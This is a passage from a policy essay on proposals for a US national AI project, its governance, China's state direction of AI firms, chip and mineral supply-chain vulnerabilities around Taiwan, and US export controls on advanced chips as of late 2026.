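The Act works well for chips and turbines, because the government can tell a manufacturer whose order to fill first, but it is less suited to AI models. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was also threatening to label the company a security risk, which implied that the same model was both dangerous to the military and essential to it. Hegseth chose the label, so the courts did not have to decide how far the Act reaches.

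In such a case, the government could argue that Claude is an existing product and that Anthropic's restrictions are only terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that a model retrained without them would be a new product, which the Act does not clearly require anyone to make. An order would also be hard to carry out if the researchers objected, since the race depends on a few hundred specialists and the Act can't stop them from resigning.

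### A merged project

Aschenbrenner thought that events would push the government much further, into some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He found it implausible that the United States would let a start-up control superintelligence, just as it would not have let one control the atomic bomb. He imagined the government working with the companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud companies and AI laboratories. He did not expect officials to seize the companies. Congress would fund the project, and the core researchers would move to a secure site.

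Competing American companies have pooled research before. In 1987, when Japanese companies were overtaking them, 14 American chipmakers formed a consortium called Sematech, and the Pentagon paid about half of its budget. The members shared work on manufacturing methods but still competed to sell chips, whereas AI companies in a superintelligence consortium would share the product itself.

Harris and Harris asked officials in dozens of departments and agencies who should own a project. They concluded that it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure facilities and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that the department could run a frontier laboratory day to day, because the work changes too quickly. Harris and Harris would therefore leave the research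 to the companies, while the department supervised at a high level and closely watched security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

They also doubted that Congress would pay for everything. The largest technology companies were expected to spend $300 billion in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of federal discretionary spending, and this year's total would be roughly two fifths. The Harrises would keep private investors by giving them the profits from any model that the project could safely sell. If laboratories merged, their market values at the time could determine each investor's share. The government would pay directly for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. It would need "no-year" money, which an agency can carry over between years, so that budget fights in Congress would not halt the work.

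Under this plan, the project might have less to offer its investors as it came closer to superintelligence, because it would be least willing to sell the models that matter most to national security. The government would then have to compensate investors or ask them to accept losses for the national good. The Harrises accept that Congress might approve the whole sum after an alarming demonstration of AI's power, but they fear that by then it would be too late to build a secure project.

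Full public ownership would be harder still. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes, and taking over a single leading developer would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Congress created a government monopoly over nuclear materials in 1946, but the government had already paid for nearly all of that industry, whereas investors have paid for AI.

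### What exists in December 2026

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a national AI project in the United States. Trump's order set no budget for it, as Scientific American noted at the time. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, later put the budget at $5 billion, with several agencies contributing. That is less than 1% of what the largest technology companies are investing this year.

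It also has a different aim, which is to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). In its first year the mission set up 297 research projects at 369 institutions and brought a supercomputer called Lux into service. One project will apply AI to the design, licensing and construction of nuclear plants. Another will try to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electric grid in a day. Companies and other partners have contributed AI tools and computing worth $2.5 billion, but the government has not taken over their laboratories or frontier models.

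Even at this size, Genesis has caused arguments about money. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, the official who leads it, has had to deny reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. A project a hundred times larger would cause the same dispute on a much greater scale.

Genesis could grow into something bigger, because it connects AI companies with the department that the Harrises would put in charge. For now it consists of research grants and partnerships. Aschenbrenner's deadline is one to two years away, and the government's relations with at least one leading laboratory have worsened.

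The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which gave the idea of an American programme to build AGI its first official backing, seems to have turned its attention elsewhere. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has ten chapters, including one on China's effort to control AI technology "from wafer to weights" but none on such a programme. This doesn't mean the Commission has withdrawn its 2024 recommendation, because it lists its requests to Congress separately. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the programme, is now the Commission's vice-chair.

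### How China directs its companies

China has its own model of mobilisation, the "whole-nation" system. The classic example is the "Two Bombs, One Satellite" programme, in which China, then a poor country, concentrated its scientists and money on a few goals. It tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970. Xi has revived the idea in a "new-type" version that is supposed to combine state direction with markets. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China self-reliant in technology, according to Lin (2026) in *Forged in a Knife Fight*.

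State investment funds provide part of the money. The best known is the national chip fund, or "Big Fund", which began in 2014 and raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third round in 2024. A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), less than a quarter of the estimated cost of Colossus 2. The AI fund seems intended more for a broad industry than for one giant laboratory.

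The quarter of a trillion dollars that Harris and Harris cite reflects generous industrial policy, but it is weak evidence of a crash programme. The state-owned Bank of China pledged one trillion yuan in loans and other finance to the whole AI industry over five years. The dollar figure is adjusted for Chinese prices, which makes sense for Chinese wages and buildings but much less for imported chips. At the market exchange rate, the pledge comes to about $27 billion a year, and borrowers have to repay much of it.

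Local governments add their own subsidies. Several cities give start-ups "compute vouchers" that cover part of the cost of renting chips, and some provinces have cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips. Local investment companies also buy shares in developers. In March 2025 Zhipu, a Beijing company, raised money from state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu.

The Communist Party has many ways to influence a private company without owning it. Chinese law requires companies to let Party members organise within them, and a 2017 law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. Companies must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer most chatbots to the public. China therefore already has a form of the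 mandatory testing that Congress is still debating, although much of the Chinese testing concerns political content.

Chinese officials seem to guard the most valuable companies. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports, that local governments told headhunters to stop approaching its staff, and that would-be investors had to go through the Party committee of Zhejiang province. The Harrises take these reports as a sign that superintelligence is a national priority. The reports could also mean that the government wants to protect a successful company from foreign poaching, and DeepSeek has continued to publish its model weights.

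Lin argues that markets have driven China's rise in AI as much as the state has. The country has about 5,100 AI companies, and Chinese commentators describe their rivalry as *neijuan*, or involution, competition so fierce that it exhausts everyone involved. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek made permanent a 75% price cut on its V4-Pro model. The companies also poach one another's researchers, sometimes for millions of dollars.

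Local officials make this harder to control. More than 30 provincial-level governments back their preferred companies, each hoping to produce the next DeepSeek. Anhui's AI plan cites competition with other regions as its reason for investing, and does not mention national security or Beijing's strategy. An order to merge the laboratories would therefore hurt both their founders and the provinces that have invested money and reputation in them.

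Even so, Beijing can overrule a company quickly. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, days before it was due to take place. It would have been the largest in history. A Chinese developer in Anthropic's position could not expect to take the defence ministry to court and win. Stopping a company is easier than making several rivals invent something together, but the episode suggests that competition limits Beijing's ability to direct companies mainly in normal times.

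In an emergency, China would also gain more than the United States from pooling its chips, because it has far fewer. The state could direct most of Huawei's AI chips to a single laboratory, but it would have to choose the right one, and the remaining companies would lose the means to compete. DeepSeek was a little-known offshoot of a hedge fund before its models became famous, and a planner choosing a national champion in 2023 would probably have chosen a different company.

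### Who would command a national project?

The Harrises themselves raise the main objection to the project they describe. They write that if security and control both worked, a handful of people would control the most powerful technology ever created. Automated researchers would make that group even smaller, because the project would no longer need the consent of hundreds of human scientists. One frontier researcher told them that a single executive might end up controlling a laboratory's most advanced work. In a national project, that person could be a general or a president.

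A country might build a national AI project to protect its democracy from China, then lose that democracy to the people running the project. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argued in 2024 that merging the Western laboratories would probably do more harm than good, chiefly for this reason. With several developers, no single group has the best AI to itself, and rivals can expose or resist an abuse. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a small example. As a separate company, Anthropic could refuse to allow mass domestic surveillance and go to court when the government retaliated, which a laboratory inside the government could not have done.

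Private control would also be risky, because a chief executive with superintelligence would answer to shareholders, or perhaps to nobody, and citizens could not vote that person out. Aschenbrenner trusts elected government more because it has a constitution, courts and long experience of controlling dangerous weapons. But constitutions and courts restrain a government partly because it needs many people to cooperate, and AI could remove that need.

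Harris and Harris propose checks modelled on the command of nuclear weapons. Several people would have to approve any major decision independently, and the project would test its own members for signs of coercion or foreign influence. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because an officer with a nuclear weapon decides roughly whether to fire and at what, whereas a person can ask an AI for almost anything. They suggest requiring somebody to validate the instructions given to the most dangerous models. If an AI became very persuasive, no member of the team should be able to consult it alone. The overseers would also talk constantly to the researchers, so that the leadership could not control what the overseers heard.

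Dividing command would help most if the people sharing it had different interests. Three officials whom the president can dismiss are a weak check on the president. A stronger arrangement would give some of the power to Congress and the courts, and let more than one institution run its own copy of the best model so that they could check each other's work. But every extra participant is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit, and the Harrises accept that security requires the controlling group to stay small. The Manhattan Project was so secret that voters had no chance to object to it, and Truman learned the details only after he became president. A few congressional leaders hid its funding from their colleagues.

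Advocates can also argue that one project is easier to halt than many. If five companies are racing and one finds that its AI is escaping control, the other four may carry on, whereas a single project can be stopped with one decision. The Harrises want the project to be able to stop if there is a serious security breach, if the technical evidence suggests that superintelligence can't be controlled, or if oversight is failing. They insist that the means of stopping it be in place well before anybody needs them.

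This is the best argument for merging, but it depends on somebody being willing to stop. The head of a project meant to beat China will be under great pressure to continue, and a secret project has few outsiders who could insist on stopping. Congress could get much of the benefit without a merger by passing a law that lets the government halt dangerous work at every company at once. Separate laboratories would then continue to check one another and the government. The one remaining advantage of a merger is that officials inside a single project would probably notice the danger sooner.

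## Where could the supply of chips and data-centre parts be cut?

An American national project would depend on factories in other countries, whoever ran it. Analysts at the research firm Rhodium Group scored countries from zero to four on each layer of AI technology, based on market share, in Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues' *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026). In semiconductors, the United States scored 0.7 and China 0.6, while a group of American allies and partners including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands scored 2.5. The semiconductor score covers tools, materials and manufacturing but not chip design, where American companies lead.

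### From design to server

An AI chip starts as a design containing tens of billions of transistors, which engineers can lay out and check only with specialised software. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens's US-based design-software business have about three quarters of the world market. In May 2025 the US government stopped them from selling to China, then lifted the ban after about five weeks. Chinese designers could have kept using their existing copies, but each new manufacturing process needs updated software. A full replacement for this software would probably take many years, because its developers would have to work closely with the most advanced factories.

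The factory uses light to print the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines (Pham and Scholten, *The Chain of Peace*, 2026). ASML built a working prototype in 2001, but manufacturers didn't sell chips made with the technology until 2019. Losing ASML would stop new factories first, while existing ones could continue for as long as they had spare parts and engineers to service the machines.

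Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). TSMC's 3-nanometre (nm) production lines, which make Nvidia's and Google's latest AI chips, have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly because the company has put off maintenance. Customers have booked all its capacity for newer 2 nm chips through 2028. A new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but customers would have to rework their chip designs before either company could make them.

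The chip then needs high-bandwidth memory. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have about 85% of that market, and the American company Micron has the rest. More than 20 significant companies made computer memory in the 1990s, but repeated gluts bankrupted most of them, and the three main survivors are wary of building too much capacity. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

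Nearly every major AI chip also goes through TSMC's packaging process, which joins the processor to its memory. CNAS reports that packaging is less of a bottleneck than it was in 2023, though a shortage led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million AI chips to three million.

Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then assemble most of the world's AI servers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 partners in Taiwan. Assembly is the easiest step to move. Nvidia announced in April 2025 that Foxconn and Wistron would build its machines in Texas, and it expected mass production to begin within 12 to 15 months.

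A server also needs cheap parts that few people outside the industry have heard of. Harris and Harris cite the management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that lets staff restart a server, check its temperature or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main processor is off. About 70% of these controllers come from one Taiwanese company, Aspeed, and its best-known competitor, Nuvoton, is also Taiwanese. Data-centre operators can't do without the controllers, because nobody can manage a hundred thousand servers by hand. They could switch to a different controller, but they would have to redesign boards and rewrite software.

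In 2021 a shortage of chips that cost a few dollars each left carmakers unable to finish cars worth tens of thousands of dollars. CNAS cites an estimate that the industry lost $210 billion in revenue.

### China's attempt to build the whole chain

China is trying to do all of this at home and has got furthest with the older parts of the chain. Its share of world production of "legacy" chips, which manage power and run sensors and motors, rose from about 17% in 2015 to 40% in 2025. Goujon and colleagues expect it to reach about half by 2030. These chips go into almost everything electrical, so American companies may come to depend on China for them.

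China is much weaker in advanced processors. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's AI chips at 7 nm, and American-led restrictions on chipmaking tools prevent it from making much more advanced chips without producing many more faulty ones. TSMC's capacity in generations newer than 7 nm is more than 11 times SMIC's and Huawei's combined capacity at 7 nm. Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could make enough processors for about 1.2 million Huawei AI chips in 2027 if many were faulty and phones took most of the capacity. If half the processors worked and half the capacity went to AI, the total could exceed six million.

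Those processors are of little use without memory. The United States has banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, so Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory. CXMT, China's main producer of working memory, planned to start mass production of HBM3, an older type of high-bandwidth memory, in 2026, but Goujon and colleagues considered the plan unproven in August. CXMT has done better with ordinary memory. It is two to three years behind the leaders, but its share of world capacity has grown from 10% to more than 16% since 2024. Another Chinese company, YMTC, had 13% of the market for storage chips in early 2026, despite American sanctions imposed in 2022.

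Foreign companies still supply about three quarters of the chipmaking tools bought in China, but their sales have stopped growing, while the five largest Chinese toolmakers have been growing by 36% a year. Naura, the biggest of them, sells almost every kind of tool except lithography machines, and in late 2025 it overtook Japan's Tokyo Electron and America's KLA in the Chinese market. YMTC, which makes storage chips, reportedly gets more than half its tools from Chinese suppliers. SMIC will find it harder to do the same, because the logic chips it makes depend more on advanced lithography.

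China is furthest behind in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secretive team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine that filled most of a factory floor. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Either date would be far quicker than ASML's 18 years. That may be possible because the team knows the method works and has hired people who have done it before, but China would also have to match the suppliers of mirrors and lasers that ASML relied on.

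Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. It projects that, with US controls strictly enforced, the American total in 2030 would be 17 times the Chinese total if China's chip production grew slowly, but only five times if it grew quickly.

### What a blockade of Taiwan would do

The supply is most vulnerable in Taiwan, because TSMC's factories, the packaging plants and many of the server companies are on one island about 160 kilometres from China. A blockade could stop the factories without damaging them by cutting their electricity, since Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and can store only about two weeks' supply of natural gas. Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026) reports the American senator Tammy Duckworth's argument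 that China is more likely to blockade Taiwan than invade it, perhaps on the pretext of maritime safety.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates the world's stock of AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach about 56 million at the start of 2027. Epoch AI, cited by Goujon and colleagues, estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China had 15%. If those shares still held at the start of 2027, the United States would have about 42 million H100-equivalents and China about 8.4 million.

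In six months of normal trade, each stock would grow about 1.8-fold (3.3^0.5). Suppose instead that a blockade stops 90% of America's new chips and leaves China with only Huawei's output. At the rates estimated for 2027, Huawei would make 0.6 million to 3 million chips in six months. If each does three quarters of the work of an H100, that would add 0.45 million to 2.25 million H100-equivalents to China's stock.

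| Compute in millions of H100-equivalents | At the start | After six months of normal trade | After a six-month blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 76 | 45 |
| China | 8.4 | 15 | 9 to 11 |

The United States would have about 40% less compute than it expected, but would keep all the compute it had at the start. Its lead over China would be between four and five to one, instead of five to one. A blockade lasting some months would therefore stop the American stock from growing much without letting China catch up. The effect would also be milder in the first months than the table suggests, because companies would still be installing chips that had left Taiwan before the blockade began. A government determined to finish one large training run could also pool the chips it had. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, far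 more than the blockade would take away.

The losses would continue after a blockade ended. An advanced wafer takes about three months to make, and a long power cut would ruin much of the work in progress. If compute would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year, and six months of blockade plus three months of restarting delayed all growth by nine months, the world would from then on have only 41% of the compute it would have had without the blockade (3.3^−0.75). Companies could make up some of this by buying chips faster later, but only if TSMC had spare capacity.

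A war that destroyed the factories would be far worse for the United States. The country would depend for years on Samsung, Intel and TSMC's American plants, while China continued to make its own chips. Even then, Huawei would need more than seven years at the highest production rate estimated for 2027 to add enough compute to match the American stock in the table. Its output would presumably grow, so it could take much less time.

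AI would be a small part of the damage from a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. Raymond Greene, who heads the unofficial American embassy in Taipei, warns in Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026) that such a conflict could cost more than the Second World War.

### What the United States buys from China

American data centres also need goods that China makes. Imports supplied about 80% of America's large power transformers in 2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. South Korea and Mexico are among the main sellers, so a Chinese export ban would lengthen the existing queue but not stop supply. China has a much stronger hold on lithium-ion batteries, making more than three quarters of the world's supply. Data centres use these batteries for backup power and to smooth sudden changes in demand. Harris and Harris warn that American data centres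 rely on Chinese factories for several key components and that moving this production to the United States would take years.

Rare earths are Beijing's best-known means of pressure. Some of these 17 metals go into very strong magnets, which are used in the motors of chipmaking tools, industrial robots and server fans. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply and its own factories buy most of it, so refineries elsewhere struggle to find enough customers.

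Germanium, a by-product of zinc, matters more directly to AI because it goes into the glass cores of fibre-optic cables. A rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary rack, and China produces about 79% of the world's germanium. Losing that supply could delay new data centres but would not shut down existing ones.

China has temporarily suspended its broadest controls on rare earths. They were due to return in November 2026, a year after a truce between Trump and Xi. On 9 November, the day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. Two weeks later it did the same for its suspended controls on gallium and germanium, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The newsletter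 Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that an earlier set of controls stayed in force throughout.

| Introduced | What the controls cover | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Gallium, germanium and antimony sold to the United States | Ban suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in magnets | In force; exporters need a licence for each sale |
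| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing equipment, some battery materials, and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The October rules would reach furthest, requiring a company anywhere in the world to get China's permission to sell a magnet, or a product containing one, if as little as 0.1% of it was Chinese dysprosium or terbium. Goujon and colleagues doubt that China could enforce this everywhere, but think that punishing a few chosen companies might be enough to get its way. The short extensions let Beijing maintain that threat during trade talks.

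### Would new factories, stockpiles and alliances help?

The main American remedy is to have TSMC build in Arizona. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's first factory there makes 4 nm chips and is now profitable. The second should begin volume production of 3 nm chips in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Until then, chips made in Arizona will be a generation behind those in Nvidia's newest systems. TSMC broke ground on the fifth factory on 4 December, as part of a $265 billion plan, but has given no date for production there.

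Its present output is still considerable. The site is supplying 100 million chips in a year to Apple alone, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). One of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation before Vera Rubin, uses about fifteen times as much silicon as a phone chip. If most of Apple's chips are phone-chip size, the same wafers could produce several million Blackwells a year, even allowing for some faulty ones. Nvidia shipped six million Blackwells in the year to autumn 2025. In an emergency, Washington could order the factory to make AI chips before phone chips.

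Chips made in the United States would still have to be packaged. When TSMC began making Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, it sent the wafers back to Taiwan for packaging. The American company Amkor is building a packaging plant nearby and expects to start production there in early 2028. The memory would have to come mostly from South Korea, whose shipping could also suffer in a war over Taiwan. Trump expects the United States to have half of the world's chip manufacturing by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Taiwanese investment will make a meaningful difference before the competition over AI reaches a decisive stage, partly because Arizona is short of workers and water. That doubt is justified if the goal is a complete American supply of the newest chips, but the existing factory is already valuable as insurance against losing Taiwan's supply entirely.

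Stockpiles suit some goods much better than others. AI chips are a poor choice because customers will buy every one now and better ones will replace them within a couple of years. Minerals don't become obsolete, and the electronics industry needs germanium and dysprosium in small amounts, so a year's supply is affordable. The Trump administration announced a $12 billion reserve of critical minerals in February 2026. It would also be sensible to stockpile management controllers and transformers, although buying spare transformers during a shortage would take them from projects that need them now.

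A stockpile also gives a country time to open new mines and refineries, which is slow. Opening a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average. Japan began looking for other suppliers in 2010, when China cut off its supply of rare earths during a dispute over islands. Japan invested in an Australian producer, Lynas, and reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to 60%, but this took more than a decade. In 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs America's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The guarantee should stop China from bankrupting the company by flooding the market, as it has done to others.

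Vetting suppliers addresses a different danger, that a foreign state might tamper with a part before delivery. A buyer can inspect samples, trace where components came from and refuse Chinese equipment for the most sensitive sites. These measures don't increase supply, and replacing a Chinese part with a Taiwanese one may make a data centre safer from tampering but more exposed to a blockade. Harris and Harris accept that such hard trade-offs exist but don't see them as a reason to abandon a national project.

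No single ally can replace the whole supply chain, so the United States has also tried to organise its partner countries. The Pax Silica Declaration, formalised in January 2026, had 14 signatories by April, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. They include the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which between them are home to ASML and produce most of the world's advanced memory and many of the chemicals that chipmakers need. Taiwan supports the declaration but has not signed it. CNAS hopes that the group will keep governments from all subsidising the same high-profile factories while neglecting lesser-known inputs. Germanium would be a good test. The United States, Canada and Belgium already have a small production network, which AI companies could help to expand by promising to buy its output. So far there is little public evidence that Pax Silica itself has increased supplies.

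### Does mutual dependence keep the peace?

Some scholars think the United States should be careful about ending these dependencies. Pham and Scholten argue that supply chains deter war when they contain parts that nobody can replace. An invader can seize an oil field and sell the oil, but if China captured TSMC's factories, they would still need Dutch parts, Japanese chemicals and American software, and the suppliers would stop sending them. China would have much more to gain from seizing TSMC if the company could run without foreign suppliers.

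This is a good argument against invading Taiwan for its chips, but China has other reasons to want the island. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that China's claim to Taiwan is much older than modern AI and that Xi has tied his legacy to it. A blockade meant to force Taiwan to submit, or to slow American AI, could also succeed even if no captured factory produced anything.

Pham and Scholten discuss the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade restrains leaders only while they expect it to continue. If they expect to lose something vital, war may look better than waiting. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the American embargo of 1941, and a few months later it attacked Pearl Harbor and seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

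American policy has already weakened China's interest in keeping TSMC running. Since 2020 the United States has progressively stopped foreign factories from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, and Chinese regulators are now considering their own ban on using foreign factories. In the table above, China loses four to six million H100-equivalents in a blockade. If American controls had already blocked all of those chips, China would lose no compute in a blockade, while the United States would still lose about 31 million H100-equivalents.

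China would still have strong reasons to keep the strait open. In 2024, 58% of its seaborne imports passed through it, including oil, coal and metal ores, and the trade was worth about $1.3 trillion, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies study reported in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). The cost of losing this trade probably restrains Beijing more than the loss of chips does, and TSMC's factories in Arizona will not reduce that cost.

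New American factories might affect Washington's behaviour more than Beijing's. Many Taiwanese speak of a "silicon shield", meaning that the United States will defend the island because it needs the chips, and they worry that each plant in Arizona weakens that motive. Advocates of reshoring can answer that extreme dependence is also dangerous. If China's leaders came to believe that the United States was close to a decisive advantage in AI, and that closing the Taiwan Strait would prevent it, they would have a new reason to close the strait. They would gain less from doing so if the United States could withstand the loss of Taiwan's factories.

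Mineral reserves, spare parts and a packaging plant in Arizona make a cut-off less damaging without depriving China of anything. Denying China chips and tools may slow its AI development, but it also gives Beijing less to lose from a crisis over Taiwan.

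## Can the United States keep advanced computing power out of China's reach?

The United States controls exports of chips and chipmaking tools through licences. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists goods, software and technology that nobody may send to certain countries or users without its permission. The controls apply even to factories in Taiwan and data centres in Malaysia, because nearly every advanced chip depends on American designs, software or machines. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the policy is really about AI and that chips are only the means. OpenAI needed about 25,000 processors to train GPT-4, and by 2030 a frontier model may need millions.

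Export controls meant to limit China's total computing power can succeed even if many chips are smuggled in. A thousand smuggled chips are little help to a developer that needs a million, whereas one smuggled shipment of nerve gas would be a disaster. BIS can let some chips through as long as China's total stays far enough below America's that Chinese laboratories can't train the largest models or run as many AI researchers. The survival argument depends on a gap like this, since a six-month lead grows only if the follower can't speed up in the same way.

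### From the 2022 rules to the H200

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for all chips above certain performance levels and, by default, to refuse them for China. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which fell just outside the limits. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst who testified to the House science committee in 2025, said that an enormous number of these chips went to China in the year before BIS closed the gap. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China that year, across all its products. DeepSeek says it trained its models only on H800s.

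After BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia sold China a weaker chip, the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before BIS restricted them too in April 2025. This bought only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at about $80,000 each. SpaceXAI paid about $32,000 per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2, including buildings. So even while the controls had gaps, they made compute much more expensive for Chinese companies.

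BIS lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025. In December Trump let Nvidia sell approved Chinese buyers the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's computing speed. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS now considers applications case by case if the chip is no more powerful than the H200 and its close equivalents. A company may send China at most one chip of a given model for every two it ships to American customers. It must certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones or take factory capacity away from them. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

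The government also takes 25% of the revenue, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary first published by Fortune. This is awkward because officials are supposed to judge each sale on security grounds, and their government now earns money when they approve one.

### The November 2026 rule

Until this autumn the controls restricted who could own the chips more than who could use them. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best processors could legally rent them in another country over the internet. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that Washington might have left this gap open on purpose. Renting let American officials see some of what Chinese companies were doing, kept business with American cloud providers, and gave Washington access it could later withdraw. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention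 to the gap, and by August the Commerce Department was mapping how Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026).

In November the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the site will provide a significant volume of compute to Chinese companies. The rule also covers compute for companies from Macau and other places under an American arms embargo, and for foreign subsidiaries of any of these companies. A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if the centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips.

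"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Colossus 2 has nearly 2,000 times the threshold amount of compute, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model. It also counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. But the same chips can train a language model, so preventing misuse of the exemption depends on reliable checks of what the customer is running.

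Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Commerce has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

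The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made abroad. When a designer that BIS has not approved orders an advanced processor, the factory must presume that the processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that factories and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

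Reports give different dates for the rule because BIS released it in stages. BIS (2026) dated its press release 15 November. The text went on public display on 16 November, which the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) gives as the date of issue. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

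In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, says that America's best AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of the newest generations, but the rule leaves the H200 licences in place. It also does not cover part of the rental market. The Carnegie Endowment finds that BIS has few tools to stop an American cloud company from renting chips in a US data centre to a Chinese customer, because the company exports nothing when it buys them. For data centres overseas, the rule depends on what suppliers know about the customers. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January, would let Commerce require licences for remote access itself, but the Senate has not passed it.

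### How much foreign compute does China get?

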